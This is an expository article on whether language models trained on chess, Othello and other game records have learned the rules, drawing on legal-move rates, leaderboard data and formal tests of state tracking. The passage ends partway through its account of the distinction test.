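# Whether a language model that makes legal moves 99 percent of the time has learned the rules of the game

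## The question and the experiments that raised it

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Most language models learn from ordinary prose, but the method works on any sequence of symbols, including written records of chess and Othello games. A model trained on enough of these records will continue an unfinished game, and its moves are nearly always legal even though nobody has given it the rules, a board or a list of permitted moves. It still makes some illegal moves, and since the early 2020s researchers and commentators have disagreed about whether such a model has learned the rules or only something that resembles them.

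Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network of 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on 16 million games from Lichess, a public chess website. The parameters started out random, and the network was trained only to predict the next character of a game record. After training, 99.8% of its moves were legal, though the rules it sometimes broke are simple enough for a child to learn. A version half the size reached 99.6%. The larger network also won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program. Copying whole games cannot account for these results, because in a random sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

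### Learning from move lists

The training task is next-token prediction. A token is whatever unit the designers cut the text into, a single character in Karvonen's case and a whole square name such as e4 in others. The model takes the tokens of a game up to some point and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares this output with the token that actually followed and adjusts the parameters so that the same token would get a little more probability next time. For a game with tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, training drives down the quantity

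−[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})],

known as the loss, which is large when the model gave low probability to the moves that the players really made.

This formula has no term for legality. The records contain only legal moves, so the model never sees an illegal move labelled as such. As *Mixture of Masters* (2026) points out in a discussion of chess language models, it has to infer legality from statistical patterns in the transcripts alone. Training still favours legal moves, but indirectly. Suppose that each token is a whole move and that the model puts a share ε of its probability on illegal moves. That leaves 1 − ε for the legal ones, which adds −log(1 − ε) to the loss at that move, or about ε when ε is small. Putting a tenth of a percent of the probability on illegal moves therefore adds about 0.001 to the loss per move. In games between people, the model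 can usually reduce its loss far more by better predicting which legal move the player chose.

The experiments use different notations. Karvonen used standard chess notation, in which "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" means that White moved a pawn to e4, Black moved a pawn to e5, and White then moved a knight to f3. This notation omits the square the knight came from. Computer programs often use a notation that gives both squares but not the piece, so "f1b5" means that whatever stands on f1 moves to b5. In Othello, discs stay where the players put them, so one square is enough to record each turn.

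None of these notations shows the board, which is part of the state of the game. The state is everything about the game so far that affects which continuations are legal. In chess, it includes the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, and castling rights, since a king that has moved and returned to its original square may no longer castle. Chess attracts researchers because, as *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, notes, a list of moves fixes the state exactly, so a program can check whether each prediction is correct.

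The nearest human equivalent is blindfold chess, in which a player hears the moves and has to keep the position in mind. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) break the task into steps in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, first circulated as *Learning Chess Blindfolded*. The model must work out whose turn it is, represent where every piece is, pick a piece that can legally move, and then move it legally. The human's task is somewhat easier, because a blindfold player already knows how the pieces move and only has to keep track of the position. The model has to work out both from the same lists of moves, and a mistake about either can lead to an illegal move.

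The most commonly quoted figure is the legal-move rate, the share of a model's proposed moves that the rules allow in the position reached. Because a model outputs probabilities rather than moves, the rate depends on how the experimenter uses those probabilities to choose a move. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so an illegal move with a probability of one in a thousand comes up about once in a thousand draws. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable continuation, so it would never produce that move as long as some legal move ranked above it. Both experiments that started the debate graded the model's top prediction.

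### Chess

Researchers had trained language models on chess records before 2021, mostly to see how well they would play. Toshniwal and colleagues wanted to know how accurately a model keeps track of a world that it encounters only through text. They used the design of the small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and trained a model of about 85 million parameters from scratch on games in the two-square notation. They took the games from Millionbase, a free collection of about 2.9 million. The largest training set held 200,000 games, or 15 million moves, and two subsets of it held 50,000 and 15,000 games.

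The notation made it possible to test where the model would move a given piece. Toshniwal and colleagues gave the model the first 51 to 100 moves of a game that was not in its training data, followed by a starting square for the next move, and took its highest-ranked token as the square it would move that piece to. They did this for 1,000 positions, leaving out pawns. The starting square held either the piece the human player moved next or, in a second version of the test, a different piece that also had a legal move.

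| Training games | Legal ending square, piece actually moved | Legal ending square, another movable piece |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% |

These figures measure how often the model found a legal square for a movable piece the experimenters had already chosen, so they are not quite legal-move rates. They still clearly improved with more data. A larger network did not make up for a lack of data, since it did worse than the small one with 15,000 training games (67.8%) and only slightly better with 200,000 (98.2%).

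The kinds of error also changed as the training set grew. With 15,000 games, the most common error, in 168 of the 1,000 positions where the prompt named the piece actually moved, was an ending square that the piece could not reach on any board, as when a bishop moves like a rook. With 200,000 games this happened once. Moves through or onto an obstructing piece fell more slowly, from 48 to 10, as did moves that left the mover's own king in check, from 40 to 12. Both kinds of mistake involve several pieces at once, and Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may avoid obstruction and check by imitating its training games, without having learned a general procedure for doing so. The results for prompts that named another movable piece fit that suggestion. On these, the model trained on 200,000 games left its king in check 49 times, 31 of them by moving a king that was not in check onto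 an attacked square. In real games people move the king when there is a reason to, but the test often required a king move when there was none.

Toshniwal and colleagues separately tested whether the model could locate the pieces. They trained a second version with a piece letter inserted before some of the moves, so that they could prompt it with a letter, such as N for knight, and see which square it named. After training on 200,000 games, this version named the square of a movable piece of the right type every time when the letter matched the piece moved next, and 99.6% of the time for other pieces. The model could therefore locate pieces almost perfectly, and most of its remaining errors came from working out which moves those locations allow.

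The 97.7% shows that the model's first choice of square was usually legal, but its ranking did not cleanly separate the legal squares from the rest. If a piece has five legal squares, for example, we can count how many of the model's five highest-ranked squares are among them. The same model scored 85.6% on this measure. Toshniwal and colleagues think this is to be expected of a model trained on real games, which contain the moves that people find worth making and few others.

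### Othello

Othello has fewer rules. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A disc may go only where it traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player with no legal move passes. The flipping makes the game hard to follow from a list of moves, because one move can turn over discs in several directions and the disc on a square can change colour many times.

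Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the initial set-up indicated which squares were neighbours. There was no token for a pass, so the model also had to infer whose turn it was. They trained it on two sets of games. The "championship" set contained about 140,000 games by strong players, taken from online archives, and they used four fifths of it for training. The "synthetic" set contained 20 million games of random legal moves. Random games contain no strategy to predict, so almost the only way for a model to lower its loss on them is to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones.

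The test covered every position in games held back from training, and an error was a top prediction that broke the rules. Othello-GPT's error rate was 0.01% after training on the synthetic games and 5.17% after training on the championship games. Before any training it was 93.29%, or about one legal move in fifteen tries, which gives a rough idea of the rate expected by chance.

The model trained on champions' games probably did worse mostly because it had fewer games to learn from. The synthetic training set was nearly 180 times as large. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a forum post on the experiment, first suggested that the network was too small to capture both legality and good strategy, but its writer later came to think the number of games was most of the explanation. Later results in chess support this. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative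 Model* (2026), models trained on half a million games made legal moves between 94.65% and 96.71% of the time over 10,000 unseen games, while models trained on 8 to 16 million games did so between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Both groups include models trained on random games and models trained on human games, so the number of games seems to have mattered more than who played them.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model might simply have memorised transcripts. In Othello, Black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. They trained a model on 20 million new random games, none of which opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. No game that opens with C5 could then match a memorised transcript. The model had an error rate of 0.02%. If the test games were spread evenly over the four openings, the error rate on those starting with C5 would be only about 0.08% even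 if they contained every error. Li and colleagues concluded that memorising sequences cannot explain the performance.

They also noted a limit to the test. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some positions that follow C5 also arise from other openings and may well have been in the training set. The forum post makes the same point and adds that more than three quarters of all legal positions must remain reachable without the missing opening, though its writer doubts that the share is anywhere near 99.98%. The experiment does rule out the explanation that the model only looks up stored move sequences. The model receives moves and never a board, so to match one of those shared positions to something in its training, it would already have to treat two different lists of moves as equivalent.

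The experiment became famous less for these error rates than for the representation of the board that Li and colleagues then reported finding inside the network. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the Othello work perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models form models of the world.

### Two arguments from the same figures

A model that errs once in ten thousand predictions invites two opposite conclusions. The first comes from what may be called the strict argument:

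1. The rules of the game settle, in every position, which moves are legal.
2. Whoever has learned the rules obeys them.
3. The model sometimes makes an illegal move.
4. Therefore the model has not learned the rules.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 is a fact about chess and Othello, and premise 3 is a measurement, so whether the argument succeeds depends on premise 2. Premise 2 sets a strict standard, under which the rarity of illegal moves makes no difference. Karvonen's model, whose moves are legal 99.8% of the time, fails it just as an untrained network does.

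The best-known advocate of something like this view is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in his June 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*. By a world model he means a stable internal representation of some part of the world, which the system updates as things change. Every conventional chess program has one, a record of which piece stands where, but Marcus argues that language models do not. In his account, they get through the opening because their training data contain the usual openings many times over, but by the middle of the game there are too many possible positions for imitation to work, and illegal moves begin to appear. He reports that ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game a reader sent him. "No experienced human chess player would ever try to do that", he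 writes. In another example, OpenAI's o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding the white king from the black queen. Marcus takes such moves as a sign that the system never formed a proper model of the board and the rules.

Marcus's position differs from the bare argument in two ways. First, his examples are general-purpose chatbots of that time, which had read about chess among many other things, not models trained only on millions of games. Indeed, he calls the Othello finding the only solid result of its kind that he has seen. Second, he grants that a world model need not be completely accurate, so he need not hold that a single illegal move settles the matter. He infers the absence of a model from the kind of mistake. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, reconstructs the underlying thought as the claim that anyone able to model the world "would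 never make these kinds of ridiculous mistakes". This is premise 2 restricted to sufficiently ridiculous mistakes. Alexander rejects it, arguing that people have world models only in the sense that their messy habits of thought approximate one when they are working well.

The lenient argument starts from the successes:

1. The model's moves are nearly always legal in games that were not in its training data.
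2. Such games are too numerous for the model to have memorised them.
3. The best explanation of nearly perfect legality without memorisation is that the model has learned the rules.
4. Therefore the model has, in all likelihood, learned the rules.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so it claims only that its conclusion is probable. Karvonen's count of new games and the missing opening in Othello support the first two premises well. Premise 3 matters most, because it assumes that memorised games and learned rules are the only serious explanations. A third could be a large collection of heuristics, local shortcuts that give the right answer in many positions without amounting to the general rule. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports a model that predicts valid moves in Connect 4 nearly every time without understanding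 any of the rules.

The researchers behind the two experiments lean toward the view that the model has learned the rules, but they are cautious about it. Toshniwal and colleagues say that such models can learn to track pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy, but they suspect that the models handle checks by imitation. Kenneth Li, in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, explains the Othello work with a parable about a crow. The crow sits outside a window and hears two friends call out their Othello moves, but never sees the board. One day it begins to call out moves of its own, almost all of them legal. Li writes that at this stage there seems to be no way to tell whether the crow is combining superficial regularities or following the game. He concludes that it is following the game only after the friends find seeds on the windowsill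 laid out like the current position, and find that rearranging the seeds changes what the crow calls. Even then he declines to say whether the crow "understands".

The legal-move rate raised the question for Li, but he based his conclusion on what he found inside the network. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, goes further in his letter *Does AI Understand the World?*, saying the same experiment showed convincingly that the network discovered both the eight-by-eight board and the rules for placing pieces on it. But he also relies on the network's internal activity. Reaching the lenient conclusion from the rate alone requires premise 3 at full strength, and rejecting the strict argument does not establish that premise. Someone can accept that a player who knows the rules may sometimes break them and still doubt that a model must know the rules if it seldom breaks them.

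## What a legal-move rate measures

The strict and lenient arguments both start from a measured rate, but "99% legal" can describe very different behaviour. The rate depends on what experimenters count as an attempted move and which positions they test, and these choices can change the rate by more than the differences people argue about.

### What gets counted

A model's legal-move rate under sampling equals, on average, the total probability it gives to legal moves. Its rate under greedy decoding depends only on whether the most probable move is legal, and either rate can be higher. Suppose a position has 40 legal moves, and the model gives each of them 2.4% and the remaining 4% to one illegal move. Sampling then produces a legal move 96% of the time, while greedy decoding always produces the illegal one. If the model instead gives 10% to one legal move and spreads the other 90% evenly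 over 100 illegal ones, greedy decoding always produces the legal move, while sampling produces an illegal one 90% of the time.

Whether moves are sampled matters a great deal to the strict argument that one illegal move proves a model has not learned the rules. Language models as usually built give every continuation at least a tiny probability, including the illegal ones, so a model that samples for long enough will make an illegal move whatever it has learned. By the strict argument, every such model fails under sampling, and no experiment is needed to show it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, avoid this by setting a minimum probability and counting a continuation as allowed by the model only if it reaches that minimum. The cut-off is a judgement, so they also check how much their results depend on it.

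Some outputs are not moves. According to the documentation in Hugging Face's *chessLLM*, a small model trained on chess games sometimes emits its end-of-game token in the middle of a live game, occasionally while it is winning. An experimenter could score that as an illegal move, a resignation or a missing answer. The problem is more common with chatbots, because they reply in prose and a program has to find the move. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), a study of language models on chess puzzles, counts a reply as a failure whenever the program cannot extract a valid move from it. A legal move in garbled notation can therefore count as a failure, just as a clearly written illegal move does. By contrast, the program in *Game Arena* (2026), which describes a series of contests between models, repairs small faults such as a missing check symbol before it judges the move.

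An unreadable reply is evidence of trouble with the answer format, but only weak evidence about whether the model knows the rules of chess. It would be better to count unreadable replies and illegal moves separately, as *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) does by recording illegal moves apart from other invalid actions. If a study combines them, its figure is a lower limit on the legal-move rate among readable replies.

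Retries can also keep disqualifications rare even when a model's legal-move rate is poor. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard of games that language models play against chess engines and one another, gives the share of moves that were legal at the first attempt. A model there gets one retry after an illegal move and forfeits the game if the retry is illegal too. *Mixture of Masters* reports that Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, allows three retries per position in its own chess games, so a model is disqualified only after four illegal attempts in a row. If those attempts failed independently of one another, a model whose moves were legal only 80% of the time would still get through about 94% of 40-move games without disqualification.

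### From moves to games

Most published rates are per move, but someone playing against the model wants to know how likely it is to get through a whole game without making an illegal move. If each move is legal with probability p, independently of the others, that probability is pⁿ for a game in which the model makes n moves.

| Legal-move rate | Clean games, 20 moves | Clean games, 40 moves | Clean games, 80 moves |
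|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 99.75% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.98% | 99.6% | 99% | 98% |

The last two rates are the ends of the range given above for chess models trained on 8 to 16 million games. In games of 40 moves, a model makes an illegal move in one game in ten at the lower rate and in fewer than one in a hundred at the higher rate. At 99%, which is only slightly lower, it makes one in a third of its games.

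These figures assume that errors are independent. Without that assumption, a model with a 99% legal-move rate could complete anywhere from 60% to 99% of its 40-move games without an illegal move. It averages 0.4 illegal moves per game however the errors are distributed. If no game contains more than one, 40% of games have an illegal move and 60% have none. If the model plays only illegal moves in one game out of a hundred and none in the rest, 99% of its games have none.

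Real errors are likely to cluster. Some games stay closer to the model's training data than others. According to the Hugging Face documentation for the small model, it makes illegal moves "more often as games get longer or stranger". When some games are hard throughout and others easy, the errors are concentrated in the hard ones, and more than 67% of games contain no illegal moves. A mistake about the position can also persist. If the model has lost track of a bishop, it will probably still have it in the wrong place on its next turn, or on its next attempt at the same turn.

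The leaderboard's game records contain some evidence of this last kind. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, has a first-attempt rate of 99.6% on chessbenchllm. If a retry were independent of the first attempt and had the same odds, the model would fail twice in a row on about one move in 60,000 and forfeit about one 40-move game in 1,600. The leaderboard lists only 118 games for the model, but it forfeited one of them at move 37 in April 2026. The chance of at least one forfeit in 118 games would be roughly 7%, so this one might be bad luck, but it is easier to explain if whatever caused the first illegal move also caused the second.

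Some games on the leaderboard may not be independent trials. In December 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, played Black against GPT-4 in three games listed consecutively in chessbenchllm's records, and forfeited each one at move 7. When the settings allow little randomness, two models can play nearly the same game repeatedly, and three forfeits then provide little more information than one.

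### How well a guesser would do

A rate of 99% is impressive only if a player who knew nothing would do much worse, which isn't true in some games. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4, the source of the Connect 4 model in MIT's account. Two players take turns dropping discs into a vertical grid with seven columns. Nobody wins by lining up four, and play continues until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if the chosen column is already full.

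Now take a "model" that gives each of the seven columns a probability of one seventh, whatever has happened so far. It keeps no record of the board, and two different positions look exactly alike to it. Let the grid have 1,000 rows. Each column can then hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, which makes 1,001 possible heights, and the share of positions in which no column is full is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

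Any column is a legal choice in all of these positions, which is how Vafa and colleagues get their figure of valid predictions in more than 99% of states. In the remaining positions, most columns usually still have room, so a guess is legal about 99.9% of the time if we count every position equally. These rates are high because the grid is tall. With six rows, as in the ordinary game, a guesser with the same knowledge of the rules would make a legal move in only six positions out of seven, or 86%.

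The Connect-4 example shows that we can't infer from a high legal-move rate that a model knows the rules without first working out how often a guesser would make legal moves. It does not show that the Othello and chess models are guessing. The Connect-4 guesser scores well only because most moves in that game are legal. In Othello, most squares are illegal most of the time, and the untrained version of Othello-GPT found a legal one in only about one try in fifteen. Training on random games cut its error rate more than nine thousandfold. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that a test should look several moves ahead, because two positions can have the same legal next moves but different legal moves later.

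Random guessing is also too low a baseline for a model trained on real games. Such a model could learn which moves are common at each stage of a game without representing the position, and many common moves are legal in many positions. The lenient argument needs a legal-move rate well above what a model could reach this way, and the random-guessing rate of one legal move in fifteen tries is little help in estimating that.

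### Rules that an average hides

Even with a low baseline, a high rate can leave room for complete ignorance of a rule, provided that the rule seldom comes into play. Here is an invented example. Suppose that some rule matters in one move out of 500, that the model breaks it half the time when it matters, and that the model never makes any other mistake. Its error rate is

1/500 × 1/2 = 1/1000,

so 99.9% of its moves are legal. If it broke the rule every single time, it would still score 99.8%, which is as high as the rate that Karvonen reported for his chess model. A different model might handle every rule equally well and err once in a thousand moves at random, and its score would be 99.9% too. Most people would say that the second model has a better claim to have learned the rules, but the rate is the same for both.

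If each error breaks only one rule, the overall error rate is f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + …, where f is how often a rule matters and e is how often the model breaks that rule when it matters. In ordinary play, some rules matter far more often than others. In chess, the ban on moving a piece through another matters on nearly every turn, while the rule against castling out of check matters in a small minority of games. An average over ordinary games therefore mostly measures how well the model follows the common rules.

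In Ludo, a race game played with dice, each player has four pieces, which leave their base only on a six, travel round the board and turn into a home path. A piece must land exactly on the last square to finish, and a roll that would carry it past is illegal for that piece. *LudoBench* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six language models, none of them a current flagship, on 480 positions built by hand, 40 for each of twelve kinds of decision. The prompt contained the rules, the position and the roll, but no list of legal moves, and the model had to answer with the number of a piece. The models ran at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding.

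Qwen-Plus, a model from Alibaba, gave illegal answers in 4% of cases on average, but in 43% of cases where the roll would take a piece past the finish. Only one other category had any errors, at 3%. With 40 positions per category, the published rates imply 17 illegal answers on the overshoot positions and one across the other 400. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had an average error rate of 8%, twice as high, but its errors were spread over almost every category and it erred on only 8% of the overshoot positions. Someone choosing between the two models by their averages would pick Qwen-Plus, despite its much higher error rate on overshoot positions.

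The sample is small, and Jain and Kumar give no confidence intervals. A standard calculation for 17 errors in 40 puts the underlying error rate between about 29% and 58%. Even the lower figure is over a hundred times the one error in 400 that Qwen-Plus made elsewhere. The 57% of answers that were legal are not evidence of partial knowledge of the rule, because the overshoot positions always offered another piece that could move. A model with no idea of the rule would often choose a legal move because it preferred the other piece. Two of the six models, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku, made no mistakes in this category, so the prompt contained enough information to get it right.

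The same experiment shows why the baseline matters. The weakest model, Qwen-2.5-7B, gave illegal answers in 39% of cases on average, but it gave none in the three categories where the player had rolled a six. Jain and Kumar suggest that these decisions are simpler. Another explanation is that a six lets a piece leave its base, which no other roll does, so more of the possible answers are legal and a guess is more likely to succeed.

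Chess models also break some rules more often than others, and which ones they break depends on how they were trained. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, models trained on random games made illegal moves overwhelmingly with the king, while models trained on large collections of selected games to predict the next token made them mostly with pawns. Models from the two groups could have the same legal-move rate but break different rules. A table with one row per rule would show this difference, which a single percentage hides.

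### How many clean moves are enough

Suppose that a tester checks n moves and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation gives a limit on how far above. If the error rate is e and the moves are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any error rate above 3/n would have produced at least one illegal move with a probability of more than 95%, so the tester can put the rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. A clean run of 300 moves, which is about seven games, supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1%. To get below 0.01%, the rate reported for Othello-GPT, a tester would need 30,000 clean moves.

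No finite number of moves brings the limit down to zero. If premise 2 of the strict argument holds, one illegal move is enough to show that a model has not learned the rules, but nobody can show from play alone that a model would never make one. The same would be true of a conventional chess program whose code we could not read.

The bound is also weaker for rules that rarely matter. In 30,000 ordinary moves, the invented rule that matters once in 500 moves comes up about 60 times. If the model makes no illegal moves, the bound on its error rate for that rule is about 3/60, or 5%, compared with 0.01% for moves in general. A rule that matters once in 10,000 moves comes up about three times, and a model that broke it half the time would still have a one in eight chance of following it all three times. Forty positions built to test such a rule would test it better than 30,000 ordinary moves.

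Repeated games weaken the bound further. In April 2026, chessbenchllm recorded three draws between GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and Maia-1900, an engine trained to play like a human of moderate strength. The model played the same side in all three, and each lasted 45 moves, contained no illegal moves and ended by repetition. If they were the same game, as they appear to be, they add only 45 moves to n, not 135. However large n is, the bound does not cover kinds of positions that the testers seldom or never reached.

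### Current models in full games

General-purpose chatbots were known for making illegal moves from the start. According to The Spectator, people who played ChatGPT against the Stockfish engine soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 saw it make many elementary blunders and illegal moves. On the leaderboard, which dates GPT-3.5 Turbo to November 2022, only 47.8% of that model's first attempts over 299 games were legal.

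Today's leading models do far better. The table shows selected results from the chessbenchllm leaderboard as of mid-November 2026. The words in brackets show how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. The last column is not from the leaderboard but is calculated using the formula for independent errors.

| Model | Games | Legal at first attempt | Clean 40-move games, if errors were independent |
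|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 13 | 99.8% | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | 36 | 99.8% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 118 | 99.6% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 61 | 99.5% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 4 | 98.7% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 11 | 98.2% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 38 | 97.2% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 (no thinking) | 20 | 93.1% | 6% |

The best general-purpose models make legal moves at least 99% of the time, but they still make illegal ones. Gemini 4 Argon reached 100.0% at its high setting, but it played only six games. If those games ran to 50 moves each, its true illegal-move rate could be as high as 1%, and it might be no more reliable than GPT-6 Astra. The estimate for Astra is more precise because it played 61 games. At the same length, those games contain about 3,000 moves, of which about 15 were illegal. That puts Astra's true legal-move rate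 between 99.2% and 99.7%, provided the moves were independent.

These rates cannot be compared directly with those of the models trained only on game records. The leaderboard's prompt, as chessbenchllm describes it, contains a diagram of the board, a coded description of the position and the list of moves so far. A general-purpose model is therefore given the positions of the pieces, which Karvonen's model had to work out from the moves. Its training text also almost certainly included the rules of chess, but chess made up only a small part of that text. The opponents also vary. Some games are against a program that moves at random, and these soon reach positions that no sensible player would allow.

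Overall ability does not explain the ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is three years older than GPT-6 Astra and far weaker at almost everything else, but it makes legal moves about as often. Changing a model's reasoning setting can affect the rate more than switching to a different model. GPT-5.5 goes from 93.1% without reasoning to 97.2% at the high setting, and Claude Opus 4.5 goes from 90.1% to 96.2%. The trained network is the same in each pair, and the rate presumably rises because reasoning lets the model check a candidate move before choosing one. It is hard to say which of the two rates measures what the network has learned, so either side of the dispute could cite the rate that supports its view.

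According to chessbenchllm's records, Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten games at its high setting on one day in March 2026. Neither side made an illegal move in nine of them, and the other had two illegal moves and continued to checkmate. On the same day, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the random mover in 19 moves without attempting an illegal move, then lost another game to it by forfeit at move 16.

Counting failures by game can also exaggerate how poorly models know the rules of chess. Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models from 2024 and 2025 play 30 games each against a random mover. On each turn, a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of the legal moves, or make a move. It lost the game if it used up ten exchanges without moving or failed three times in one exchange to give a valid action. On average, such failures ended 71.9% of games for ordinary models and 24.4% for models trained to reason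 before answering. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, had no such failures and won all 30 of its games. Because a model could copy a move from the list, it did not need to know how the pieces move. The losses from these failures must therefore have come largely from trouble with the procedure, and a game without them would have been little evidence that the model knew the rules.

The information available to the model matters at least as much. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) reports results for twelve recent models in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with 357 scored trials for each model in each of two settings. In the "sighted" setting, eleven of the twelve lost no more than 2.2% of their trials through an invalid action or a missing command. When the experimenters restricted what the models could observe, GPT-5.5 still lost only 0.6% this way, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's losses rose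 from zero to 13.2% and Mistral Large 3's from 1.1% to 93.8%. A change in knowledge of the rules is very unlikely to explain Mistral's increase, since the same model played in both settings. Qwen 3.7 Max's losses fell from 25.5% to 3.4%, but the count combines illegal moves with missing commands, so it is unclear whether those losses had anything to do with the rules.

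## Recovering the rules exactly

Arguments over legal-move rates are hard to settle because nobody can say what rate would be high enough. Some researchers therefore define how a model would behave if it had learned the rules perfectly, then measure how far a real model departs from that. A model can depart by allowing moves that the rules forbid or by excluding moves that the rules permit.

### Soundness and completeness

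Let s be a legal sequence of moves. Write W(s) for the set of moves that the rules allow next, and M(s) for the set of moves that the model treats as possible next. A model is sound if, after every legal sequence that has a legal continuation, M(s) contains at least one move and

M(s) ⊆ W(s),

so that any move it produces is legal. It is complete if, after every legal sequence,

W(s) ⊆ M(s),

so that it never rules out a legal move. A model that is both sound and complete has M(s) = W(s) everywhere, and this is what it means to recover the rules.

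Two simple players of the cumulative Connect-4 game show that a model can have either property without the other. The first always drops its disc in the leftmost column that has room. It is sound because it never makes an illegal move, but it excludes nearly every legal game. The second is the guesser that picks any of the seven columns at random. It is complete but not sound, because it keeps choosing full columns. Premise 2 of the strict argument, that whoever has learned the rules obeys them, requires only soundness, which the first player has.

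What M(s) contains depends on how the experimenter turns probabilities into moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* includes a decoding policy in its definition of soundness. Under greedy decoding, for example, the model picks one move in each position, so M(s) has a single member and the model cannot be complete wherever the player has more than one legal move. To test completeness, an experimenter has to look at the probabilities of moves that the model did not choose.

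Vafa and colleagues define a model as having recovered the rules if, after every legal sequence, it allows exactly the continuations, of any length, that the rules allow. They prove that this is equivalent to allowing exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence. The first condition implies the second because a single move is itself a continuation. The second implies the first because both the model and the rules allow a continuation exactly when they allow each of its moves at the point where it is played.

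This result applies only to exact agreement after every legal sequence, so it does not by itself justify the move-by-move testing used in the chess and Othello experiments. A model can predict almost exactly without having nearly recovered the rules, as the Connect-4 guesser shows. The usual tests also grade only the model's top choice, so they don't measure completeness.

### How two positions can look alike

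Describing a game as a deterministic finite automaton helps show what a one-move test misses. The automaton has a finite number of states, including a start state, and a table that gives the next state for each state and move. An illegal move leads to a reject state that no later move can leave. Othello fits this description because it has a finite number of positions.

Take a Connect-4 game with two columns, each of which holds three discs. A move is the number of a column, and play continues until both columns are full. The state is the number of discs in each column, so there are 16 states besides the reject state. The one-move game "1" leads to the state (1, 0), and the game "2" leads to (0, 1). Both columns are open in either state, so the legal next moves are the same. Here is what happens if the players keep choosing column 1:

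| Continuation | After the game "1" | After the game "2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1, 1 | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 1, 1, 1 | illegal | (3, 1) |

Every continuation of one or two moves is legal after both games. Among three-move continuations, 1,1,1 is legal only after "2" and 2,2,2 is legal only after "1". A model that confused the two states would get the legal moves right for two turns, and would get them wrong on the third only if the two discs just played had gone into the same column.

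A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s generalizes this idea. Two sequences are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton can express the rules if and only if the sequences fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. Any two of its states can therefore be told apart by some continuation that is legal from only one of them, though it may be long. A tester can thus check whether a model tracks the state by comparing the continuations it allows, without looking inside it.

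Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the set of continuations that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second, but legal from both if the last move is removed. In the small game, the boundary of (0, 1) against (1, 0) has ten members: 1,1,1, three continuations of four moves, and six of five. In larger games the boundary can be much harder to reach. Vafa and colleagues show two seven-column boards that have the same legal next moves and share about 8.8 × 10²⁷ legal continuations of 29 moves, none of which separates them.

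There is some evidence that real models confuse states of this kind. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that was trained to predict moves in a million Othello games, then trained further to output the board. It often recovered only "enough of" the board to work out the legal next moves. The paper suggests that models applied to new tasks tend to group different states that have the same legal next moves, as a model might group "1" with "2".

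### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues turned the theorem into two tests. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, such as "1,2" and "2,1" in the small game. They sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first sequence, then check whether the model also allows each of them after the second. The pair fails if the model disallows any of them. Compression precision is the average over many states, and a perfect model scores 1. Because a larger sample could only reveal more disagreements, the published scores are upper limits.

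The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states. Let B be the true boundary between the states and B′ the boundary implied by the model's own judgements. Let D be the set of continuations that are legal after the first sequence but not the second, and D′ the set that the model allows after the first but not the second. The two scores are

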